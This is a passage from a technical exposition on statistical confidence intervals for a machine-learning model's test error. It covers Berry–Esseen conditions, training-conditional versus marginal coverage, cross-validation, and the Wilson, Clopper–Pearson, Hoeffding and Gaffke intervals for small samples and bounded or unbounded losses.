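For 0-1 loss, let $p = R(\hat f_n)$ be the model's error rate and $q = 1-p$. The third absolute central moment of the loss is $pq(p^2+q^2)$. Dividing by $(pq)^{3/2}$ gives the ratio that Zolotukhin, Nagaev and Chebotarev (2018), in *On a bound of the absolute constant in the Berry–Esseen inequality*, use for variables with two values:

$$\beta_n = \frac{p^2+q^2}{\sqrt{pq}}.$$

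The numerator always lies between 1/2 and 1. So $\beta_n/\sqrt m$ tends to zero exactly when

$$m\,p(1-p) \to \infty \quad \text{in probability}.$$

When $p$ is small, $mp(1-p)$ is close to the expected number of mistakes on the test set. For 0-1 loss, the condition that $mp(1-p)$ grows without bound cannot be weakened. If $mp(1-p)$ stays bounded, most of the probability falls on a few possible numbers of mistakes, as with the threshold learner, so the standardised number of mistakes cannot approach a continuous distribution.

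The condition limits how quickly the error rate may fall as the training sample grows. If the error rate falls like $1/\sqrt n$ and the test set is a fixed share of the data, the expected number of mistakes grows like $\sqrt n$ and the interval is asymptotically valid. If it falls like $1/n$, the expected number of mistakes stays bounded and the condition fails, unless the test set grows faster than the training set.

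The Berry–Esseen bound also limits the error of the normal approximation at a given test-set size. He and Cheng, citing earlier work by Schulz, note that the smaller constant 0.4097 is valid at every sample size for variables with two values. A classifier with an 8% error rate has $\beta_n = 3.14$, so with 1,000 test examples any one-sided probability is off by at most 4.1 percentage points. The largest actual gap is about 3 points. Lowering the bound to 1 point would take about 16,600 test examples, or about 163,000 for a classifier with a 1% error rate.

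### Other losses

$\beta_n$ does not depend on the scale of the losses, so small losses alone do not violate the condition. Suppose a regression model's prediction errors are normal with mean 0 and a standard deviation that shrinks as the training set grows. The squared error then has $\beta_n \approx 3.07$ at every $n$, so the condition holds whenever $m \to \infty$. With 0-1 loss, however, improvement changes the shape of the distribution, because mistakes become rarer but each still has a loss of 1.

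If the loss never differs from its mean by more than $B$, its third absolute central moment is at most $B\sigma_n^2$, so $\beta_n \le B/\sigma_n$. For bounded losses, it is therefore enough that $m\sigma_n^2 \to \infty$.

This matters when comparing two classifiers. If exactly one of them is correct on a share $d$ of the population, the variance of the difference in their 0-1 losses lies between $d(1-d)$ and $d$. Two algorithms that learn nearly the same classifier from large samples will have a small $d$, even if both make many mistakes. The paired interval then needs $md$, the expected number of disagreements in the test set, to grow without limit. This condition may fail even when both separate intervals are valid. For the pair with 100 disagreements on 1,000 examples, the normal approximation depends on those 100 examples.

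### The model need not converge

The proof does not require $\hat f_n$ to approach any fixed model, because $T_n$ measures the distance from the current model's own risk in units of that model's own standard deviation. The mean and variance may therefore keep changing as $n$ grows. For the algorithm whose models have error rates of 6%, 8% or 10%, the rate could keep varying among these values. The condition would still hold as long as $m \to \infty$, because the error rate never comes near 0 or 1, and the interval would cover whichever rate the analyst's model has.

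Other uses of held-out data often require more of the fitted function. In cross-fitting, an analyst fits a function on one part of the data and averages it over another part to estimate a fixed feature of the population. Lei (2025) notes in *A Modern Theory of Cross-Validation through the Lens of Stability* that the fitted function must converge fast enough to a well-defined target. Otherwise its error can bias the estimate of the population feature. When the analyst is instead estimating the model risk, a poor fit raises both the risk and its estimate.

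The number of input variables may also grow at any rate, because each test example contributes a single loss. Kim and Ramdas (2020) use the same property in *Dimension-agnostic inference using cross U-statistics*. They use one half of the data to choose a direction and the other half to compute an average along it. Given the first half, each example contributes one number to the average, which has a normal limit whether the dimension is small or far larger than the sample.

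### Most training sets or every training set

Convergence in probability means that, for any margin, the share of training sets whose coverage is off by more than that margin tends to zero, but at every $n$ some training sets may still have bad coverage. Suppose that, with probability $1/n$, an algorithm produces a model whose error rate is exactly $1/m$. That model makes no mistakes on about 37% of test sets, and the Wald interval is then the single point 0, which misses the true rate. Its coverage can therefore be no higher than about 63% at any sample size. Both theorems still hold because such models become rarer as $n$ grows.

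The exceptions cannot be common within any sizeable group of training sets. Suppose an analyst reports an interval only if the training data meet some criterion, such as a low training loss, which happens with probability $\pi$. The average coverage over those training sets differs from the nominal level by at most $\mathbb{E}|C_n - (1-\alpha)|/\pi$. This bound tends to zero if $\pi$ stays above some fixed positive number, but it need not if hardly any training set meets the criterion.

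For coverage to be right for every training set, the largest $\beta_n$ over all models that the algorithm could produce must be small compared with $\sqrt m$. The 2018 paper on sensitivity analysis gives sufficient conditions of this type for a class of distributions. It is enough that the variances stay above a fixed positive number and that a moment of order slightly above two stays below a fixed limit. With 0-1 loss, it is enough for every possible model to have an error rate between some $p_0 > 0$ and $1-p_0$.

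In problems with two classes, noisy labels can keep every model's error rate away from 0% and 100%. If even the best possible classifier is wrong 5% of the time, no model has an error rate below 5%. No model has an error rate above 95% either, because reversing its answers would give a classifier with an error rate below 5%. With 10,000 test examples, the Berry–Esseen bound is then at most 1.7 percentage points for every training set.

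A closely related idea is uniformity over populations and fitting methods, which statisticians call honesty. In *Bootstrapping and Sample Splitting For High-Dimensional, Assumption-Free Inference*, Rinaldo, Wasserman and colleagues (2016) split the data in half, choose and fit a model on one half and compute intervals on the other. They want the lowest coverage over all fitting procedures and all populations in a class to be at least $1-\alpha$ in the limit, because in practice analysts plot the data, remove outliers and try several models, and no theorem about one specific procedure would cover all of that.

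Rinaldo and colleagues state coverage marginally, but a marginal guarantee that holds for every training procedure also holds for every model. One such procedure ignores the data and always returns the same model $f$, so its marginal coverage is the coverage for $f$. For the Wald interval with 0-1 loss, an honest guarantee is impossible unless the class of populations and models excludes error rates arbitrarily close to 0 or 1.

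### Weaker conditions

The third moment makes the proof short, but the result does not need it. Suppose that a regression model's prediction errors follow a Student distribution with five degrees of freedom. Their squares have a finite variance but an infinite third moment, so $\beta_n$ is infinite and the Berry–Esseen bound is useless. The weaker Lindeberg condition requires that, for every $\varepsilon > 0$,

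$$\mathbb{E}\big[Z_i^2\,\mathbf{1}\{|Z_i| > \varepsilon\sqrt m\} \mid \mathcal{D}_n\big] \xrightarrow{p} 0,$$

where $\mathbf{1}\{\cdot\}$ is 1 if the statement in the braces is true and 0 otherwise. It means that no few test examples may account for a noticeable share of the total variance. The third-moment condition implies it, because the left-hand side is at most $\beta_n/(\varepsilon\sqrt m)$.

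Uniform integrability of the squared standardised losses is a sufficient condition that is often easier to check. For any tolerance, some cutoff $K$ must keep $\mathbb{E}[Z_i^2\,\mathbf{1}\{Z_i^2 > K\} \mid \mathcal{D}_n]$ below it for all $n$ and all training sets. The Lindeberg condition then follows because $\varepsilon^2 m$ exceeds any $K$ once $m$ is large enough. The Student example satisfies uniform integrability if only the scale of the errors changes. Cross-validation needs a similar condition, along with one on the stability of the algorithm.

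One can also prove the normal limit without the Berry–Esseen bound. The 2026 paper on marginal permutation gives the argument in detail, under a condition on moments of order $2+\delta$. Every sequence of sample sizes has a subsequence along which this condition holds for almost every sequence of training sets. For each such sequence of training sets, the losses form an ordinary triangular array with nonrandom means and variances, so the classical central limit theorem applies. Because such a subsequence always exists, the conditional probabilities converge in probability.

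The variance estimate also converges under the Lindeberg condition. We can split the average of the $Z_i^2$ into the contribution from values with $Z_i^2 \le \varepsilon m$ and the contribution from larger values. The first has variance at most $\varepsilon$, and the expectation of the second tends to zero, so the average tends to 1.

A single theorem can also replace the normal limit and Slutsky's theorem by bounding the error of the normal approximation to the ratio with $\hat\sigma$ in the denominator. In *On the Berry–Esseen bound for the Student statistic*, Pinelis (2011) reviews such bounds, including one by Shao that tends to zero under the Lindeberg condition, and derives new ones with smaller constants. The new bounds are still loose at ordinary sample sizes. For the classifier with an 8% error rate and 1,000 test examples, the best of Pinelis's six sets of constants for i.i.d. data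 gives a bound of 78 percentage points, compared with 4.1 points when $\sigma_n$ is known.

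## How does coverage given the training data differ from coverage on average?

The meaning of "this interval has 95% coverage" depends on two separate choices: whether the coverage is training-conditional or marginal, and whether the target is the model risk or the algorithm risk. Averaging over training sets does not turn an interval for the model risk into one for the algorithm risk, because marginal coverage of the model risk still compares each interval with the risk of the model that produced it.

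### What an average can hide

Suppose an algorithm produces a model with a true error rate of 10% for half of all training sets and 2.3% for the other half. With 900 test examples, the standard errors of the test error rate are 1 and 0.5 percentage points. Over many simulated runs of the whole procedure, an interval extending 1.645 points on either side of the test error rate contains the true error rate 95% of the time. That margin is 1.645 standard errors for the 10% model, which gives 90% coverage, and 3.29 standard errors for the 2.3% model, which gives 99.9% coverage. The marginal coverage is 95%, but no training set has that coverage. The Wald interval avoids this problem by estimating the standard error from the test losses of the model being evaluated.

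If an interval's coverage is at least 95% for every training set, its average coverage over training sets is also at least 95%, however the training sets are distributed.

Marginal coverage does limit how common bad training sets can be. Write $U(\mathcal{D})$ for the probability that the interval misses its target given the training data. If the average of $U$ is 5%, Markov's inequality gives

$$\mathbb{P}\big(U(\mathcal{D}) \ge u\big) \le \frac{0.05}{u}.$$

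If coverage averages 95% over training sets, at most half of them can have coverage of 90% or less, at most one in ten can have coverage of 50% or less, and at most one in twenty can have zero coverage.

Some methods for prediction sets come close to that last extreme. A prediction set is a range for the answer $Y$ of the next example, not for an error rate, and its coverage given the training data is the share of new examples whose answers fall inside their ranges. Split conformal prediction fits a model on one part of the data and sets the width of the ranges from the model's errors on the rest. *Training-conditional coverage for distribution-free predictive inference* (Bian and Barber, 2023) shows that, with 1,000 examples in the second part and a nominal level of 95%, the coverage is at least 91.1% for at least 95% of data sets, whatever algorithm fits the model. *Theoretical Foundations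 of Conformal Prediction* (2024) shows that this coverage has exactly a Beta distribution when the errors have no ties, with a standard deviation here of 0.7 percentage points. Full conformal prediction and the jackknife+ use every example both to fit models and to set the width. For these methods, Bian and Barber construct algorithms that, in large samples, produce ranges that hardly ever contain the answer for almost one training set in twenty. *Algorithmic stability implies training-conditional coverage for distribution-free prediction methods* (2023) shows that assuming stability, meaning that small changes to the training data have little effect on the predictions, can restore the guarantee.

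### The variance of a test-set error

The second choice, between model risk and algorithm risk, matters because the measured error $\hat R$ varies for two reasons. The law of total variance separates them. For any training data $\mathcal{D}$, the measured error has mean $R(\hat f)$ and variance $\sigma^2(\mathcal{D})/m$, where $\sigma^2(\mathcal{D})$ is the variance of that model's loss on a new example. Therefore

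$$\operatorname{Var}(\hat R) = \mathbb{E}\big[\operatorname{Var}(\hat R \mid \mathcal{D})\big] + \operatorname{Var}\big(\mathbb{E}[\hat R \mid \mathcal{D}]\big) = \frac{\mathbb{E}[\sigma^2(\mathcal{D})]}{m} + \operatorname{Var}\big(R(\hat f)\big).$$

The first term is the average variance given the training data, and it shrinks as the test set grows. The second is the variance of the model risk across training sets, which does not depend on the size of the test set. The sample variance $\hat\sigma^2$ is an unbiased estimate of $\sigma^2(\mathcal{D})$ for every training set, so the squared standard error $\hat\sigma^2/m$ estimates only the first term.

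Consider an algorithm with an algorithm risk of 10%, and suppose that the model risk varies across training sets according to a normal distribution with a standard deviation of one percentage point. With 10,000 test examples the standard error is 0.3 points, and the 95% interval extends 0.59 points on either side of the measured error. Over fresh draws of both data sets, the measured error has a standard deviation of

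$$\sqrt{0.3^2 + 1^2} = 1.04 \text{ points}.$$

The measured error falls within 0.59 points of its own model's risk 95% of the time. It falls within 0.59 points of the algorithm risk with probability $2\Phi(0.588/1.044) - 1$, which is about 43%. A larger test set lowers this coverage, because the interval shrinks around a number that typically lies most of a point away from 10%:

| Test examples | Standard error (points) | Coverage of the model risk | Coverage of the algorithm risk |
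|---|---|---|---|
| 1,000 | 0.95 | 95% | 82% |
| 10,000 | 0.30 | 95% | 43% |
| 100,000 | 0.09 | 95% | 15% |
| 1,000,000 | 0.03 | 95% | 5% |

The 43% is an average over training sets for which coverage differs widely. If the trained model's true error rate is exactly 10%, its interval contains the algorithm risk 95% of the time. If the error rate is 11%, the interval contains the algorithm risk about 11% of the time, and at 12% it almost never does. In all three cases, the interval contains the model's own risk 95% of the time.

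To cover the algorithm risk 95% of the time, the interval would have to extend about 2.05 points on either side, 3.5 times as far as it does. The analyst cannot learn this from the test set, because one fitted model gives only one draw from the distribution of model risks, and one draw contains no information about the spread.

### Retraining on more data, and retraining several times

Many analysts split their $N$ examples to measure the error and then refit the model to all of them for actual use. Bates and colleagues show that this adds a third term. If $R_n(\mathcal{A})$ is the algorithm risk at the smaller training size and $R_N(\mathcal{A})$ the one at the full size, then

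$$\mathbb{E}\big[(\hat R - R_N(\mathcal{A}))^2\big] = \mathbb{E}\left[\frac{\hat\sigma^2}{m}\right] + \operatorname{Var}\big(R(\hat f_n)\big) + \big(R_n(\mathcal{A}) - R_N(\mathcal{A})\big)^2.$$

The last term reflects the refitted model's larger training set, which usually means that the measured error overstates that model's error. Bates and colleagues simulated least squares regression with the number of input variables growing in proportion to the sample size. Even after they used the true bias to correct the centre of the interval, its coverage did not approach the nominal level. They consider the shortfall too small to be a major concern in practice.

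Training several models gives some information about the spread of the model risk, but the spread of their measured errors on one test set is a biased guide to it. For binary classification, *On the Variance of Neural Network Training with respect to Test Sets* (2023) gives the variance of the measured error across training runs, averaged over test sets, as

$$\frac{\text{average error rate}}{2m} + \left(1 - \frac1m\right)\operatorname{Var}\big(R(\hat f)\big).$$

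The formula assumes that the runs are calibrated, which means that among the examples that a share $q$ of the runs label positive, a share $q$ must really be positive. Two models with the same true error rate can have different measured error rates on a finite test set because they make mistakes on different examples. With an average error rate of 10% and 10,000 test examples, this effect alone produces a standard deviation of 0.22 percentage points in the measured error rates. If the true error rates had a standard deviation of only 0.1 points, the measured ones would have a standard deviation of about 0.24 points. Treating that figure as the real variation between models would overstate it by more than a factor of two.

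*Assessment of Multiple-Biomarker Classifiers* (2019) argues that performance given one training set is the wrong thing to report for medical tests that combine several biological measurements. Such a classifier will change as its makers collect more data, the paper reasons, and its performance can then move well outside an interval that reflects only the finite test sample. The paper cites an exchange between Tibshirani and Dave over a published model. When the training and test sets were swapped, applying the original training procedure to the new training set did not reproduce the model. An independent test set could not have exposed this, because it measures how well one model predicts, not whether the procedure would produce that model again. The argument applies to someone judging the training procedure, not to a hospital that uses one finished version of the classifier.

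### When the two targets are interchangeable

The difference between the targets matters only relative to the width of the interval. To see when it disappears, split the standardised error for the algorithm risk into two parts:

$$\frac{\sqrt m\,\big(\hat R - R_n(\mathcal{A})\big)}{\hat\sigma} = \frac{\sqrt m\,\big(\hat R - R(\hat f_n)\big)}{\hat\sigma} + \underbrace{\frac{\sqrt m\,\big(R(\hat f_n) - R_n(\mathcal{A})\big)}{\hat\sigma}}_{G_n}.$$

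The first part has a standard normal limit under the conditions for the usual test-set interval. By Slutsky's theorem, the sum has the same limit if $G_n$, the gap between the two risks measured in standard errors, converges to 0 in probability. The interval for the model risk is then also asymptotically exact for the algorithm risk.

This condition is also necessary. Given a training set for which $G_n$ is close to $g$, the interval contains the algorithm risk with probability close to

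$$\Phi(z_{\alpha/2} - g) - \Phi(-z_{\alpha/2} - g),$$

which equals $1-\alpha$ at $g = 0$ and falls as $g$ moves away from zero in either direction. No training set can therefore make up for the shortfall of another, and the average approaches $1-\alpha$ only if the gap vanishes for nearly all of them.

For the interval's coverage of the algorithm risk to approach 95%, the gap between the two risks must shrink faster than the standard error. If the standard deviation of the model risk shrinks like $1/\sqrt n$ and $m = n$, it shrinks at the same rate as the standard error, and coverage of the algorithm risk stays below 95% at every sample size. Schulz-Kümpel and colleagues require the faster convergence, which holds, for example, when a method chooses from a class of functions of fixed complexity (a fixed VC dimension) and the loss is the squared error.

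Least squares regression shows the condition at work. Suppose $Y$ is a linear function of $p$ input variables plus normal noise with variance $\omega^2$, the inputs are normal, and $n$ is much larger than $p$. A formula in the proofs of Bates and colleagues then implies that the model risk is approximately

$$R(\hat f_n) \approx \omega^2\left(1 + \frac{\chi^2_p}{n}\right),$$

where $\chi^2_p$ is a chi-squared variable with $p$ degrees of freedom and hence variance $2p$. The standard deviation of the model risk is therefore about $\omega^2\sqrt{2p}/n$. The loss on a test example is the square of a normal variable with variance close to $\omega^2$, so its standard deviation is about $\sqrt2\,\omega^2$ and the standard error is $\sqrt2\,\omega^2/\sqrt m$. Dividing the first by the second gives

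$$\frac{\text{standard deviation of the model risk}}{\text{standard error}} \approx \frac{\sqrt{pm}}{n}.$$

For $n = m = 1{,}000$ and $p = 10$, the ratio is 0.1 and the interval covers the algorithm risk 94.9% of the time, so the two targets are interchangeable in practice.

Coverage of the algorithm risk falls when the test set is much larger than the training set or when the model has many input variables. With a million test examples and the same 1,000 training examples, the ratio is about 3.2 and coverage drops to about 44%. When $p$ is not small compared with $n$, the same proof gives a ratio of about $\sqrt{pm/(n(n-p))}$. With 500 variables and $n = m = 1{,}000$, the ratio is 1 and coverage is about 83%. Doubling $n$, $m$ and $p$ together leaves both figures unchanged, so more data does not help if the number of variables grows in proportion.

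### Training on one loss and reporting another

Least squares has an advantage in this calculation, because the analyst fits the model by minimising the same loss that the test set measures. Near its minimum the expected loss is flat, so small differences between fitted models hardly change the risk. O'Connell and Speiser describe this through the training influence, the effect of one training example on the model's expected loss, multiplied by the training size. If its variance is $\sigma_T^2$, the model risk of many smooth methods has a variance of about $\sigma_T^2/n$, and the gap $G_n$ has a standard deviation of about

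$$\sqrt{\frac{m}{n}\cdot\frac{\sigma_T^2}{\sigma^2}}.$$

They show that $\sigma_T^2$ tends to zero when the reported loss is the same smooth loss that the method minimises, as when logistic regression is fitted by maximum likelihood and evaluated by log-loss. With a different loss, $\sigma_T^2$ may not tend to zero.

A simple example shows the effect. Suppose waiting times follow an exponential distribution with mean 1, and the model always predicts the average of the $n$ training times, which minimises the squared error. If the analyst also reports squared error, the model risk is 1 plus the squared error of the average. Its variance is about $2/n^2$, and the gap vanishes as $n$ grows with $m = n$. If the analyst instead reports absolute error, the expected error of a prediction $c$ is $c - 1 + 2e^{-c}$, which has a slope of 0.264 at $c = 1$. The variance of the model risk is then about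 $0.264^2/n = 0.070/n$, while the variance of the loss is 0.459. With $m = n$, the standard deviation of $G_n$ approaches 0.39, and the coverage of the algorithm risk stays at about 93% however large the sample. With ten times as many test examples as training examples, it is 78%.

Stability offers a more general route to the same condition. Luo and Barber measure it by $\beta$, the root mean square change in the loss on a new example when the algorithm loses one training example. For a deterministic algorithm they prove that

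$$\Big(\mathbb{E}\big[(R(\hat f_n) - R_n(\mathcal{A}))^2\big]\Big)^{1/2} \le \sqrt n\,\beta.$$

When the stability parameter $\beta$ is of smaller order than $1/\sqrt n$, the gap between a trained model's error and its algorithm's average error tends to zero, so evaluating the model and evaluating the algorithm are essentially the same question. Confidence intervals require more, because the gap must also be small relative to the standard error. With as many test points as training points ($m = n$), the bound guarantees that an interval for one error also works for the other only if $\beta$ is of smaller order than $1/n$.

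The bound can also be much larger than the actual gap. In the regression with 1,000 training examples, 1,000 test examples and ten variables, $\beta$ is about $2\omega^2\sqrt{10}/1000$. The bound then allows a gap of 4.5 standard errors, but the actual gap is 0.1 standard errors. Removing a training example changes the loss on a new example mainly through the new example's noise, which averages out in the risk. A method that fails this stability condition may therefore still have interchangeable targets.

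### Why cross-validation has no coverage given the training data

With a separate test set, the test examples are still random after the training data are fixed. In $k$-fold cross-validation, each of the $N$ examples helps to train $k-1$ of the $k$ models, so fixing the training data of all the models fixes the whole data set. For given folds and random seeds, this also fixes the held-out losses, the interval and the $k$-fold test error that the interval is meant to contain. The interval's coverage given the training data is therefore always 0 or 1.

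A single fold is still an ordinary test set for the model trained on the other folds. Given the examples outside fold $j$, model $j$'s losses on the fold are i.i.d., so the Wald interval computed from them has the usual training-conditional coverage for that model. But with 1,000 examples and ten folds, this interval uses only 100 losses and is about three times as wide as one that uses all 1,000. Pooling the folds removes the conditional guarantee, because each model's test examples are training examples for the other nine.

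The division into folds is still random when the data are fixed, so one could ask what share of divisions produce an interval that contains its target. That share would describe the effect of shuffling the data, not of sampling them from the population. O'Connell and Speiser show that, in large samples and under conditions on the model, shuffling contributes a negligible part of the variance of a $k$-fold estimate. Leave-one-out cross-validation has only one possible division, because every fold is a single example.

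Coverage statements for cross-validation are therefore marginal, meaning that 95% of the intervals contain their targets over repeated draws of all $N$ examples. This is true of both Bayle and colleagues' theorems on the $k$-fold test error and results centred on the algorithm risk, whichever target the estimate follows more closely. Given the whole data set, $U(\mathcal{D})$ for cross-validation always has the most extreme distribution that Markov's inequality allows. The interval is certain to contain its target for 95% of data sets and certain to miss it for the other 5%, and the analyst cannot tell from the data which kind they have.

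## What if the test set is small or errors are rare?

With 0-1 loss, the Wald interval needs $mp(1-p)$ to be large, so a test set with thousands of examples can still be too small if the model makes only a few mistakes on it.

### Few expected mistakes

Given the training data, the number of mistakes $K$ on $m$ test examples has a binomial distribution. If $m$ is large and the true error rate $p$ is small, this is nearly a Poisson distribution with mean $\lambda = mp$. The 95% Wald interval for $\lambda$ is then about $K \pm 1.96\sqrt K$.

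Suppose $\lambda = 3$. With no mistakes the interval is the single point 0. With one mistake its upper end is 2.96, just below 3, and with nine or more its lower end is at least 3.12. The interval therefore contains 3 only if the model makes between two and eight mistakes, which has a probability of 79.7%. Nearly all the misses come from test sets with zero or one mistake, where the interval makes the model look better than it is.

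*Interval Estimation for a Binomial Proportion* (Brown, Cai and DasGupta, 2001) shows how abruptly coverage can drop. At a true rate of 0.5%, the nominal 95% interval has 94.5% coverage with 591 examples and 79.2% with 592. The extra example moves the upper limit for a single mistake from just above 0.5% to just below it, so the interval no longer contains the true rate for the 15% of test sets with exactly one mistake. Coverage recovers to 94.8% at 953 examples, then drops to 85.2% at 954, when the same thing happens for test sets with two mistakes.

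When errors are more common, coverage jumps by less as the true error rate changes. With 100 examples, it is 95.2% at a true error rate of 10.6% and 91.1% at 10.7%. Many textbooks allow the Wald interval if the expected number of mistakes is at least five or ten. Brown and colleagues put its lowest coverage in large samples at 87.0% with the threshold of five and 90.5% with the threshold of ten. Below these thresholds, coverage can get arbitrarily close to zero. With 0.1 expected mistakes, it is at most 10%.

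### The Wilson and Clopper–Pearson intervals

Edwin Wilson's interval, from 1927, keeps the normal approximation but drops the estimated variance. It contains every candidate rate $p$ that lies within $z$ of its own standard errors from the measured rate:

$$|\hat R - p| \le z\sqrt{\frac{p(1-p)}{m}}, \qquad z = z_{\alpha/2}.$$

Squaring both sides gives a quadratic inequality in $p$, whose solutions run between

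$$\frac{K + z^2/2}{m+z^2} \pm \frac{z\sqrt m}{m+z^2}\sqrt{\hat R(1-\hat R) + \frac{z^2}{4m}}.$$

If $K = 0$, the lower limit is 0 and the upper limit is $z^2/(m+z^2)$. With no mistakes in 100 examples, the upper limit is $3.84/103.84$, or 3.7%.

The Clopper–Pearson interval, from 1934, uses the binomial distribution itself. Its lower limit $p_L$ is the rate at which $K$ or more mistakes would have probability $\alpha/2$, and its upper limit $p_U$ is the rate at which $K$ or fewer would:

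$$\mathbb{P}_{p_L}(\text{at least } K \text{ mistakes}) = \frac{\alpha}{2}, \qquad \mathbb{P}_{p_U}(\text{at most } K \text{ mistakes}) = \frac{\alpha}{2}.$$

Software usually computes the limits as quantiles of beta distributions, $\text{Beta}(K, m-K+1)$ for the lower and $\text{Beta}(K+1, m-K)$ for the upper. If $K = 0$, the lower limit is 0 and the upper limit solves $(1-p_U)^m = 0.025$. With $m = 100$, the upper limit is $1 - 0.025^{1/100}$, or 3.6%.

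| Mistakes in 100 | Wald | Wilson | Clopper–Pearson |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0% to 0% | 0% to 3.7% | 0% to 3.6% |
| 1 | −1.0% to 3.0% | 0.2% to 5.4% | 0.03% to 5.4% |
| 3 | −0.3% to 6.3% | 1.0% to 8.5% | 0.6% to 8.5% |
| 10 | 4.1% to 15.9% | 5.5% to 17.4% | 4.9% to 17.6% |

The differences get smaller as the number of mistakes grows. For the classifier with 130 mistakes in 1,000, the Wilson interval runs from 11.1% to 15.2% and the Wald interval from 10.9% to 15.1%.

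In the case with three expected mistakes, the Wilson interval contains the true rate whenever the model makes six mistakes or fewer, so its coverage is 96.6%. The Clopper–Pearson interval also contains it at seven mistakes, so its coverage is 98.8%. Brown and colleagues report that the Wilson interval's lowest coverage in large samples is 92% if the expected number of mistakes is at least one, and 93.6% if it is at least five. Coverage can be lower when the true rate is very close to zero. With 0.18 expected mistakes it falls to 83.8%, because even one mistake puts the lower limit just above the true rate. Brown and colleagues fix this by replacing the lower limit for one mistake, about $0.18/m$, with $0.051/m$, and they make similar changes for two and three mistakes.

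The Clopper–Pearson interval's coverage never falls below the nominal level, whatever the error rate or test size, so the guarantee holds for any training set. Brown and colleagues call the interval "wastefully conservative" because its actual coverage can be far above 95%, and they recommend it only to users who insist on guaranteed coverage. For up to 40 test examples, they prefer the Wilson interval or a similar Bayesian one. For more than 40, they suggest the Agresti–Coull interval, which adds about two mistakes and two correct answers to the counts and then applies the Wald formula.

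An analyst who wants only an upper limit on the error rate can allow the full 5% chance that the limit falls below the true rate. With no mistakes in $m$ examples, the limit is $1 - 0.05^{1/m}$, or roughly $3/m$. Showing at 95% confidence that an error rate is below 0.1% therefore takes about 3,000 test examples with no mistakes.

### Losses between 0 and 1

Binomial formulas do not apply to partial credit or other losses with intermediate values. If every loss lies between 0 and 1, Hoeffding's inequality of 1963 bounds the probability of a large error in the average:

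$$\mathbb{P}\big(|\hat R - R(\hat f)| \ge t \mid \mathcal{D}\big) \le 2e^{-2mt^2}.$$

Setting the right-hand side equal to $\alpha$ and solving for $t$ gives the interval

$$\hat R \pm \sqrt{\frac{\ln(2/\alpha)}{2m}},$$

which at 95% extends $1.36/\sqrt m$ on either side. Its coverage is at least 95% at every $m$, but its width ignores the data. Even when the losses vary as much as they can, with a standard deviation of 0.5, the Wald interval extends only $0.98/\sqrt m$. If the standard deviation is 0.1, Hoeffding's interval is almost seven times as wide.

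The empirical Bernstein interval, which Maurer and Pontil published in 2009, uses the sample standard deviation $\hat\sigma$:

$$\hat R \pm \left(\hat\sigma\sqrt{\frac{2\ln(4/\alpha)}{m}} + \frac{7\ln(4/\alpha)}{3(m-1)}\right).$$

The second term allows for the chance that the sample understates the variance. At 95% it is about $10.2/(m-1)$, which makes it the larger term in small samples. With 1,000 examples and $\hat\sigma = 0.1$, the interval extends 0.020 on either side, compared with 0.043 for Hoeffding and 0.006 for Wald. With 100 examples and the same $\hat\sigma$, the interval is hardly narrower than Hoeffding's. As $m$ grows, the second term becomes negligible relative to the first, which stays 1.51 times as large as the Wald margin.

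Guaranteed coverage no longer requires such a wide interval. In 2005 Norbert Gaffke proposed a test for the mean of non-negative data and conjectured that it was valid. *A New Confidence Interval for the Mean of a Bounded Random Variable* (Learned-Miller and Thomas, 2019) studied the resulting interval, and Vlassis and Thomas proved the conjecture in 2026. The interval holds the observed losses $L_1, \dots, L_m$ fixed and gives them random weights $D_1, \dots, D_m$, with another weight $D_0$ for one imaginary extra loss. The weights are drawn uniformly from all sets of non-negative weights that add up to 1. The lower limit is the $\alpha/2$ quantile of the weighted average with the extra loss set to 0, $\sum_{i=1}^m D_i L_i$. The upper limit is the $1-\alpha/2$ quantile with the extra loss set to 1, $D_0 + \sum_{i=1}^m D_i L_i$. For 0-1 losses, these limits equal the Clopper–Pearson limits.

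Ming, Ramdas and colleagues (2026) prove in *A triply efficient finite-sample confidence interval for bounded means* that the width of Gaffke's interval approaches that of the Wald interval as the sample grows. In their simulations with 1,000 uniformly distributed losses, Gaffke's interval had an average width of 0.0367. This is about 3% wider than the normal formula gives with the true variance, and less than half the width of Hoeffding's interval (0.086).

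Small samples show the price more clearly. Abraham (2026), in *Exact, narrow and fast*, considered losses of 0, ½ and 1 and computed the exact coverage of several nominal 95% intervals at 3,321 combinations of their probabilities, including extreme ones. With 30 examples the results were:

| Interval | Lowest coverage | Average width |
|---|---|---|
| Wald | 31.4% | 0.237 |
| Student's t | 31.4% | 0.251 |
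| Gaffke | 95.4% | 0.268 |
| Hoeffding | 99.1% | 0.470 |
| Empirical Bernstein | 100.0% | 0.847 |

Student's t interval replaces 1.96 with a larger number to account for having to estimate the variance, assuming the data are normal. This does not help when nearly all the losses are equal, because the estimated variance is then often zero. Gaffke's interval is only 13% wider than the Wald interval on average.

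### Losses with no upper limit

Squared error and log-loss have no largest value. For such losses, Bahadur and Savage (1956) showed in *The nonexistence of certain statistical procedures in nonparametric problems* that no useful interval for the mean is valid for every distribution. *Theoretical Foundations of Conformal Prediction* gives a version for data unbounded in both directions. If an interval has coverage of at least $1-\alpha$ for every distribution with a finite mean, it must contain any given number, however far from the true mean, with probability at least $1-\alpha$.

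A test set can easily miss rare, enormous losses. Take any population of losses and replace one in 100,000 of them with a huge value $u$. A test set of 1,000 examples contains none of the huge losses 99% of the time, and it then looks just like a test set from the original population. The mean, however, has risen by about $u/100{,}000$, which can be arbitrarily large. An interval that covers the new mean 95% of the time must therefore contain that mean in at least 94% of test sets from the original population. *Distribution-Free Conditional Median Inference* (2021) gives a short proof using a distribution that takes only the values 0 and $u$, so the upper limit has the same problem even when losses are known to be non-negative. A lower limit is still possible in that case, because Gaffke's test of whether the mean is at most some value requires only that the losses are independent and non-negative.

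This does not contradict the central limit theorem, because the sample size needed for the normal approximation depends on the distribution and can be arbitrarily large.

To get a guarantee, the analyst needs information that the test set cannot provide. *Empirical Bernstein and betting confidence intervals for randomized quasi-Monte Carlo* (2025) avoids the theorem by assuming a known finite range. A known bound on the variance also works, and *Catoni-style confidence sequences for heavy-tailed mean estimation* (2022) notes that some such bound on a moment is necessary. If the standard deviation of the loss is at most $s$, Chebyshev's inequality guarantees 95% coverage for $\hat R \pm 4.47\,s/\sqrt m$, which is 2.3 times as wide as a Wald interval with standard deviation $s$.

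Analysts can sometimes set an upper limit on the loss themselves. Log-loss is minus the natural logarithm of the probability that the model gave to the correct answer. If the model never gives any answer a probability below 0.001, its log-loss cannot exceed 6.91, and the intervals for bounded losses apply once the losses are divided by 6.91. Analysts can also cap a loss after computing it, but the interval then describes the capped loss.

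### Resampling the test set

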